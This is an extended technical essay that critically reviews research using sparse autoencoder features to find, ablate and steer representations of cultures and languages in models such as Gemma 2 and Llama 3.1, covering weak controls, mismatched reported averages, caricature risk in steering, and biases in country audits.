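Random features are a weak control under either method. If 20 of 16,384 features are active on a token, at least one of ten random features will be active on only about one token in 80, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. If the researchers used directional ablation, the control is only slightly stronger. Ten random directions would contain about 0.3% of the squared length of a 3,584-entry Gemma 2 9B vector, while the ten most active features could contain a large part of it. A fair control would remove features that are as active as the selected ones on the same questions but have a ν near zero.

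Accuracy could also fall because the removed features detect the country's name, even if the model's knowledge of the country is intact. The paper's example asks for the most famous traditional sport in the UK and offers ping pong, silat, soccer and wrestling. Without the words "the UK", there is no way to tell which answer is intended, so accuracy would fall towards chance, which is 25%. Running the same questions with the country's name deleted would show how low accuracy falls for this reason alone.

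A similar doubt applies to the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where Zou and colleagues place the most sensitive layer at 4 of 32. When they compared questions with fill-in-the-blank sentences, the top features mainly reflected the format until about layer 19. That comparison used 32,768 features, the same number as the Llama autoencoders, so it was probably run on Llama. If so, the features in layer 4 whose removal does the most damage are more likely to represent the format of the prompt than a culture.

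### A matrix for cultures

An average accuracy can't show whether the damage is specific to the target culture. To test this, researchers need a matrix like the one for XWinograd, plus a column of unrelated questions in the same multiple-choice format to reveal general damage and a row for equally active, unselective features as a control. The table shows invented changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

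| Features removed | China | Japan | Greece | Mexico | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −20 | −6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Japan | −5 | −18 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Greece | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | −19 | −20 | −18 | −21 | −17 |
| Unselective, equally active | −3 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 |

Removing the features for China or Japan mainly affects questions about that culture, with some overlap between the two. Removing the Greek features has little effect, though they may be highly selective. Removing the Mexican features harms performance on questions about their own culture the most, but it harms performance on every other kind of question nearly as much. A table that showed only the effect on each target culture would make the Mexican features look best.

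If each culture's accuracy comes from the run without its own features, a 26-point drop in Gemma's average accuracy fits either the pattern for China or the one for Mexico. If the researchers had instead removed features for one culture and then tested all 14, even a 26-point loss on that culture would lower the average by less than two points. Zhao and colleagues did compare target cultures with others in their test on vision-language models, but they tested neurons rather than features.

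### Removing the same amount from active features

Qian and Scherrer used a stricter control in their study of how models choose an output language. They looked for pairs of translation prompts that contained the same sentence, where the model did well on one prompt and badly on the other. They then copied the model's vector at the last token of the good prompt into the bad one and checked the output language. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the vector at layer 16 was often enough to switch the output to English.

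To see which parts of the vector mattered, they first removed the features that were active on fewer than 90% of the good prompts. These features tend to represent the content of particular sentences. For the control, they removed an equal number of randomly chosen active features from the copied vector, and adjusted the amounts so that both removals were equally large. The table shows the percentage of outputs in English for six pairs of translation directions.

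| Copied vector | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60 | 39 | 78 | 91 | 88 | 57 |
| Without sentence-specific features | 60 | 84 | 79 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
| Without random active features | 49 | 56 | 54 | 68 | 79 | 10 |

Removing random features reduced the share of English in five of the six pairs, in one case from 57% to 10%. Removing random features can therefore have an effect when they are active, so the small effect of Zou and colleagues' random control may only mean that most of its features were inactive. Removing features also shortens the vector, so Qian and Scherrer ran a further control that restored its original length, which made no measurable difference.

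They also tested features selected for their association with a language. They ranked features by how differently they responded to the two prompts in a pair, checked by hand that the top ones matched the language, and kept three to seven per layer. They subtracted the features for the unwanted language, added the features for English, or did both. The output was in English 0–5% of the time, the same as with no intervention, while using whole vectors produced English 76–97% of the time. Using up to 100 features or making the change four times as strong didn't help. Selected features also didn't switch the language in a Qwen model.

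A short list of features seems to capture the English signal poorly. In layer 13, a weighted combination of the top 50 features reproduced 80% of the squared length of the difference between the average vectors for the two prompts. In layer 15, where the switch to English begins, the top 50 reproduced only 48%, and the top 100 reproduced just 54%.

Closely related languages showed the opposite result. Fifty features could reproduce 91–95% of the difference between Norwegian and Swedish prompts, or between Ukrainian and Russian prompts, in layers 24 and 25. But changing those features didn't switch the language, and even copying the whole vector switched it in only 6–7% of cases. Features can therefore capture a difference well at a position where changing it has little or no effect on the language.

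This result doesn't contradict the damage that Deng and colleagues found, because Qian and Scherrer tested whether changing one token in one layer switched the output language, not whether it made the model worse at predicting text in a language. Qian and Scherrer also point out that the language choice could depend on other tokens or on several layers together.

### Class-selective units in image networks

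Earlier work on image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing it affected overall accuracy. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of removing units, using a term in the loss that discouraged or encouraged it. Networks trained to have much less selective units classified images about as well as before, and those trained to have more selective units did worse.

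Overall accuracy is unsuitable for measuring the effect of removing a group feature. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that only one class depends on can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. This may be why *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found selectivity more informative about a unit's importance to particular classes than about its importance to overall accuracy. For a Greek feature, the relevant measure is likewise how much removing it affects answers to questions about Greece compared with other questions.

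The training experiment also has no direct counterpart for autoencoder features. An image network's units are part of the network, so making them less selective changes how it works. But researchers can train a new autoencoder with more or less selective features without changing the language model. A feature's selectivity therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder divides the model's vectors. This is another reason not to infer a feature's importance from its selectivity, and it didn't apply to image networks.

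Redundancy is a problem in both cases, since other units or features may carry the same information as the one removed.

### Ranking features by their effect

Removing many thousands of features one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate each feature's effect from a gradient. The attribution of feature $j$ is

$$A_j = f_j(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}$$

where $m$ is a number such as the model's score for an answer, and the gradient says how fast $m$ changes with the feature's activation. The product estimates how much $m$ would fall if the feature were set to zero, assuming that $m$ changes in a straight line.

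Attribution and firing rate can rank features in opposite orders. A feature that has an activation of 10 on every text and a gradient of 0.01 has an average attribution of 0.1. A feature that has an activation of 2 on a fifth of the texts and a gradient of 0.5 has an attribution of 1 when active and 0.2 on average, so its estimated effect is twice as large even though it fires a fifth as often. The estimate can still be wrong when features replace one another, because the gradient describes only small changes to one feature at a time.

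An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, compared the two rankings for spatial reasoning in English, Chinese and Arabic. The model had to work out where objects are relative to each other, which direction someone faces after several turns, or where a series of movements ends. The most frequently active features partly overlapped across languages, and the features ranked highest by attribution overlapped substantially less, though the researchers give no figures for either. They conclude that the model reaches similar answers in different languages through different internal processes.

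If this holds for cultures, researchers who rank features by how often they fire could overestimate how much two groups share inside the model. Selectivity is a different measure from firing frequency, and in the same study, the features most selective for spatial properties also had disproportionately high attributions, which suggests selectivity can be a useful guide to importance.

The evidence from removing features is harder to interpret. An and colleagues report that removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on the direction task and 14.5% on the movement task, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect. But the two Qwen models they tested scored only 23–28% on the direction task, about the same as guessing among four options. Scores that low can't fall by 29 percentage points, and a relative fall of 29% would take the best score from 28% to about 20%,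 below chance. An and colleagues also found almost no information about direction in the model's vectors, so it's unclear what ability the removal could have damaged.

The lower overlap by attribution may also come from the measurement. The paper lists the amount of autoencoder training text separately for each language, which suggests that each language had its own autoencoder. Features with the same number would then be unrelated, and the researchers would have to match them by direction. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features had no match in other autoencoders, so a ranking by frequency would favour features that are easier to match. Attributions may also be noisier than firing rates because they depend on the gradient as well as the activation, and this noise would lower the overlap even if the model worked identically in every language. Comparing two halves of the English texts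 under each ranking would show how much overlap to expect within a single language.

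## Rankings used for steering, language identification and audits

Researchers also use ranked features to steer a model's output towards a culture or language, identify the language of a text, and audit which country a model's answers resemble when the prompt doesn't mention one.

### From a ranking to a steering vector

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its internal activations while it generates text. Zou and colleagues build this vector from the directions of two lists of features:

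$$v = 2\,\bar{d}_{\text{target}} - \bar{d}_{\text{distractor}} \qquad h' = h + s\,v$$

Here $\bar{d}_{\text{target}}$ is the average direction of the features chosen for the target culture by ν and Δ, $\bar{d}_{\text{distractor}}$ is the average direction of the features to suppress, $h$ is the model's vector and $s$ is the steering strength. Every feature on a list counts equally, however high its score. The paper doesn't explain how the distractor features were found.

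Doubling the target average has the side effect of pushing the model towards whatever the two lists share. Suppose the target average is $c + g$ and the distractor average is $w + g$, where $g$ is the shared part, such as a general direction for countries. The steering vector is then $2c - w + g$, whereas without the doubling $g$ would cancel, leaving $c - w$.

Khanuja and colleagues weight the features instead. They average the max-pooled activations of each country's assertions, keep only the features they selected by mutual information, and call the result the country's prototype, $p^c$. The steering vector is

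$$v = \sum_j \delta_j\,d_j \qquad \delta_j = p_j^{\text{target}} - \bar{p}_j^{\text{others}} \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,v$$

The weight $\delta_j$ is the mean-difference score ν, computed on max-pooled activations. The researchers illustrate the prototypes with invented features for rice, baseball and tea. The last row of the table applies their formula to the United Kingdom.

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
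|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Weights for steering towards the UK | −2.33 | −2.17 | 4.17 |

Steering towards the UK adds tea and subtracts rice and baseball, even if the text has nothing to do with either.

Max pooling gives brief, strong activations a large weight. Feature A from the pooling example, which fires only on the word "Greece", could get a weight of 12 even though its mean over a 48-token text is 0.25. With α at 0.5, steering adds 6 times the feature's direction to every vector it modifies, which is 24 times its average contribution to a Greek text.

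Zou and colleagues steer only one layer in each model, layer 25 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Khanuja and colleagues steer every layer, or every fourth layer with their widest autoencoders.

### Accuracy on questions about eight cultures

Zou and colleagues tested steering on multiple-choice questions about eight cultures. The table shows accuracy in percent without intervention, with a prompt that sets the culture, and with feature steering.

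| Model and method | Assam | China | Spain | Greece | Indonesia | Iran | N. Nigeria | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no intervention | 60 | 57 | 63 | 54 | 62 | 59 | 59 | 68 |
| Llama, culture prompt | 57 | 61 | 75 | 62 | 66 | 64 | 56 | 76 |
| Llama, feature steering | 62 | 65 | 68 | 60 | 67 | 63 | 62 | 73 |
| Gemma, no intervention | 49 | 51 | 57 | 50 | 49 | 54 | 49 | 68 |
| Gemma, culture prompt | 57 | 50 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 64 | 49 | 74 |
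| Gemma, feature steering | 58 | 58 | 64 | 57 | 60 | 68 | 52 | 76 |

The paper also prints an average for each method, but many of these don't match the average of the eight columns. The next table compares the two averages and includes the remaining methods. Layer-level steering uses the model's whole vectors instead of autoencoder features.

| Method | Llama, printed | Llama, recalculated | Gemma, printed | Gemma, recalculated |
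|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58 | 60.3 | 56 | 53.4 |
| Culture prompt | 63 | 64.6 | 60 | 59.3 |
| Non-culture steering | 60 | 60.5 | 55 | 55.5 |
| Layer-level steering | 56 | 61.6 | 58 | 56.4 |
| Feature steering | 66 | 65.0 | 64 | 61.6 |
| Prompt and feature steering | 65 | 65.0 | 62 | 62.1 |

At least six of the 12 printed averages don't match the accuracies for individual cultures, even allowing for rounding. For example, the 56% average for layer-level steering in Llama is lower than the method's accuracy on any of the eight cultures.

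If the printed figures cover all 14 cultures in the Cultural Probe Corpus, layer-level steering must have lowered Llama's accuracy on the other six from 55% to 48.5%, even though it raised accuracy on these eight by 1.4 points. That is possible, but the paper describes the experiment as covering eight cultures and mentions no others in connection with the averages, so the recalculated figures are safer to use.

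The recalculated averages make feature steering look less impressive. Its advantage over the culture prompt is 2.4 points in Gemma but 0.4 in Llama, where it does better on four cultures and worse on the other four. Because the paper rounds each accuracy to a whole percentage point, each recalculated average could be off by up to half a point, which is more than Llama's 0.4-point difference. Zou and colleagues conclude that steering alone has the highest average in both models, but in the recalculated averages, steering combined with the prompt does equally well in Llama and slightly better in Gemma.

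They also claim that steering helps most for cultures with little training data and makes results more even across cultures. The Llama results partly support this. The prompt lowers Llama's accuracy by three points on both Assam and Northern Nigeria, while steering raises it by two points on Assam and three on Northern Nigeria. In Gemma, however, steering widens the gap between the best and worst cultures from 19 points to 24, because the United States gains eight points and Northern Nigeria only three.

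The steering strength needs tuning for each culture, and the paper doesn't mention a separate set of questions for tuning it. If the researchers tuned it on the test questions, steering had an advantage that a fixed prompt did not.

### Creative writing judged by language models

Khanuja and colleagues tested steering on open-ended writing prompts, such as requests for a recipe for a local dish, a story about a boy and his kite, or an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old. They compared steered answers with unsteered answers to prompts that included "I am from" and the country's name. Two language models judged which answer was more faithful to the culture and which contained rarer cultural content. If the judges disagreed, the researchers counted the comparison as a tie.

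In Gemma 2 9B, steering without the country's name won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. On rarity, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering combined with the name won 55% on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

The table shows wins, ties and losses against naming the country without steering. Thailand had 19 wins, 3 ties and 3 losses on faithfulness, while steering alone lost more often than it won for Egypt and Israel.

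| Country | Steering alone | Steering and name |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 5 / 9 / 11 | 13 / 7 / 5 |
| Israel | 5 / 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 / 6 |
| Russia | 10 / 5 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 8 |

Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vectors for these countries carry relevant knowledge but don't identify the country. Their feature catalogue fits this explanation for Egypt, which shares its "unique" feature for Islam with Turkey. Steering the model with that feature could produce a story set somewhere in the Middle East, which the judges would score low as a story about Egypt.

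The comparison favours steering in two ways. The prompt "I am from Greece" doesn't ask for a Greek story, so a model can reasonably answer a question about photosynthesis without mentioning Greece. A prompt that asks for lesser-known Greek customs would be a stronger baseline. The steering vectors also come partly from assertions that GPT-4.1 wrote when asked for lesser-known customs, which may explain why rarity improves more than faithfulness.

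### The risk of caricature

The published examples show what the judges rewarded. Asked to review an imaginary gadget, the model steered towards India described a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric aroma that causes a spiritual awakening in the kitchen. The review scored 7 out of 10 for faithfulness and 6 for rarity. Without steering, a prompt that named India produced a review of a tea-making machine, which scored 7 and 2. For the kite story, steering towards Egypt and also naming it in the prompt produced a narrator called Ka-Ra and a kite decorated with hieroglyphs and the god Horus. That story scored higher on both measures than the one produced by naming Egypt alone, which was about a boy called Youssef.

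Outsiders also know about spices and ancient gods, and many Egyptians might not recognise their lives in the kite story. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures, but their scores may not detect this, and readers from each country would be better judges of it.

The formula itself tends to produce exaggeration. Subtracting the other countries' average removes what cultures have in common, such as eating breakfast or missing a grandparent, and leaves what sets the target apart. Raising α adds more of what is distinctive. But an ordinary Egyptian story about a boy and a kite would consist mostly of things that also happen elsewhere, so the text that differs most from other countries' texts isn't the most faithful one.

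### Responding to text and changing it

Selectivity scores measure how a feature responds to input text, but steering depends on how the feature changes the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose separate input and output scores. They first multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, then list the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

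The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. To calculate the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly increase the feature's activation:

$$S_{out} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}} \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If steering raises the probability of a token from the list from almost zero to 0.8 and gives it the top rank, the output score is about 0.8.

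The two scores are rarely high for the same feature. In a sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. For example, feature 9508 in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Feature 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

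Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores. With a cut-off of 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes the same tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. The table shows scores for Gemma 2 9B.

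| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's figures. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered results, the filter raises the score by 86% in layer 20 but only 21% in layer 31, so something else in the setup must account for the rest of the improvement. Prompting still scores about twice as high as the filtered features.

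A feature that detects the word "Indian" in an early layer could rank near the top by any selectivity score and still be a poor way to change what the model writes. At best, amplifying it might work like inserting the word into the prompt. That would fit Zou and colleagues' finding that a culture prompt adds almost nothing once the model is steered, but Khanuja and colleagues found in a test that naming the country did add something.

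A feature with a low output score may still be useful for steering, because the score covers only the next token after one neutral phrase. A feature for Greek food might raise the probability of "lamb" only after a question about Easter, and so score close to zero. Steering at layer 4 raised Llama's accuracy on cultural questions by almost five points, although output scores at that depth were near zero in the Gemma models. Researchers could calculate the output score with prompts that suit the feature.

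*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rankings. Across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not work best. Features whose directions resembled that of a classifier for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well. The paper suggests adding such features because an autoencoder may have split one concept across several features, and a short list may include only one of them.

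### Steering a language with all its features

Andrylie and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B by adding all of a language's features in every layer, each scaled in proportion to its highest activation. They justify using so many at once by noting that these features often fire together in ordinary text. They generated 100 texts per language from an empty prompt.

More steering produced more texts in the target language but also more incoherent ones. In some cases, the model kept to the conventions of the text. For example, when steered towards German while writing Python code, it kept the code in English and wrote the sentence inside the quotation marks in German.

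The researchers also found that activating a language's features barely changed the model's perplexity on that language but could raise it sharply on others. This makes sense because a push towards Thai changes little in a Thai text but a lot in a French one. Suppressing the features had produced the reverse pattern.

The autoencoder's training text may matter too. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent rarer languages weakly, so their steering vectors may activate features tied to English without isolating the target language. If so, the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were trained mainly on English, are a poor source of vectors for languages such as Thai.

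### Language features as switches

Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by steering with the difference between the model's average vectors for two languages, instead of with feature directions. They use the features only to choose where to add this vector. To move a text from French to Japanese, they add it to a token only if the top two French features are active there. This method needs features that detect a language reliably, which selectivity scores are meant to find.

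The models were asked to continue a text in a different language, and a separate language identifier checked the result. The experiments compared the usual method, which adds the vector to every token in one layer, with the gated method in three consecutive layers. The table shows averages over nine languages, calculated from the published results. The loss is on texts in languages other than the original one.

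| Model | Success, every token | Success, gated | Loss, every token | Loss, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.9% | 88.5% | 4.92 | 4.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 88.1% | 4.28 | 3.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 89.7% | 3.93 | 3.29 |

Gating gave a higher success rate in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and language, and a lower loss in 25. The largest gain in success rate was for Chinese in Llama, from 77.0% to 91.2%. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate for Chinese fell from 84.7% to 71.9%.

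The lower loss is the clearer benefit, and it follows from the design, because a French gate should stay closed on Korean text. The comparison doesn't include the loss for the unsteered models, so it doesn't show how much steering raises the loss overall. It also counts any continuation in the right language as a success, even if the text makes no sense.

The gate opens at any activation above zero, so a feature with a high ν can still be a poor choice. A gate using feature 13788, the Chinese feature that also responds to Japanese, would open on at least some Japanese tokens. Selecting gate features by their margin over the runner-up language would work better.

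### Identifying the language of a text

Andrylie and colleagues used their features as a language classifier. They counted how often each language's features fired over all tokens and layers, ignoring activation strength, and chose the language with the highest count. They tested the method on texts in 15 languages from WiLI-2018 and compared it with fastText, a small and fast text classifier.

With Llama 3.2 1B, the method did slightly worse than fastText when it used features and poorly when it used neurons. With Gemma 2, features and neurons were both broadly comparable to fastText overall but weaker on certain languages. The features were selected without WiLI-2018, so these results are good evidence that as a group they track language in new texts. The results are weaker evidence about any single feature, because a sum over dozens of features can be accurate even if some of them are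 not.

The count is biased towards languages with more features. Suppose Thai has 50 features and Korean has 20, and each fires on half the tokens in its language and on none in the other. In a text with 10 Thai tokens and 20 Korean ones, the Thai features fire 250 times and the Korean features 200 times, so the classifier chooses Thai for a text that is two thirds Korean. Dividing each count by the number of firings expected per token in that language, 25 for Thai and 10 for Korean, gives the correct token counts of 10 and 20. Andrylie and colleagues report that this bias affects mixed-language texts and the Gemma results.

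For plain language identification, fastText is more practical because the feature method has to run a language model and its autoencoders. But features show what the decision is based on. In an English sentence about a songwriter, features in the first three layers fired on words such as "has" and "the", one in layer 4 fired on whole phrases, and some in layer 15 fired on nearly the entire sentence.

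### Which country a neutral answer resembles

Khanuja and colleagues used their country prototypes to audit Gemma 2 9B. They gave it the creative-writing prompts without naming a country, recorded the selected features' activations on each answer, and compared them with every prototype:

$$\text{bias}(y, c) = \cos\big(a(y) - \mu,\; p^c - \mu\big)$$

Here $a(y)$ contains the answer's max-pooled activations, $p^c$ is the prototype of country $c$, and μ is the average of all 22 prototypes. The cosine is 1 when the two differences point in the same direction. This comparison produced the shares mentioned earlier, 33.1% for the United States and 26.9% for the United Kingdom. An even split would give each country 4.5%.

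A concentration index measures the imbalance and is 0 when all countries have equal shares. It was 0.333 for neutral prompts, 0.115 when prompts named each country, 0.051 with steering alone and 0.045 with both steering and named countries. The fall under steering is partly a result of the method, because the steering vector consists of the same features and prototypes that the audit uses to classify the answers. The index also doesn't measure whether each answer matches its intended country. It would be the same if all the answers steered towards Greece matched Italy and all those steered towards Italy matched Greece.

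Although the prompts that named a country covered all 22 countries, 19.8% of the answers were closest to the United States and 15.5% to the United Kingdom. Either the model kept writing Anglo-American text for people who said they were from elsewhere, or the measure favours these two countries.

It could do so because it always chooses a country, even for an answer with no cultural content. In the example with rice, baseball and tea, an answer that activates none of the three features has a cosine of 0.26 with the United States, −0.14 with Japan and −0.16 with the United Kingdom, so it counts as American. After the subtraction, such an answer becomes −μ, which tends to be closest to the country that has least in common with the average. An explanation of photosynthesis could easily be such an answer, although the example doesn't show that the same thing happens with the real prototypes. Real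 answers are also much longer than the one-sentence assertions used to build the prototypes, and max pooling gives longer texts higher activations.

The language of the texts is another possible cause. The assertions and most of the autoencoders' training text are in English. If some of the selected features respond to ordinary English-language storytelling and fire slightly more on texts about the United States and the United Kingdom, any story written in English will move towards the prototypes for those two countries.

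The overlapping British labels probably have the opposite effect, because answers that would otherwise count towards the United Kingdom's share can go to England or Scotland instead.

Researchers could measure the bias by running the audit on new texts of known origin, including texts with no cultural content. Suppose it labelled 80% of American texts as American, but also 20% of all other texts. If the true share of American answers is $t$, the reported share would be $0.8t + 0.2(1-t)$, so a reported share of 33.1% would mean a true share of about 22%.

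The American default is probably real, whatever its exact size, because Arif and colleagues found signs of it in three other models without using country prototypes.
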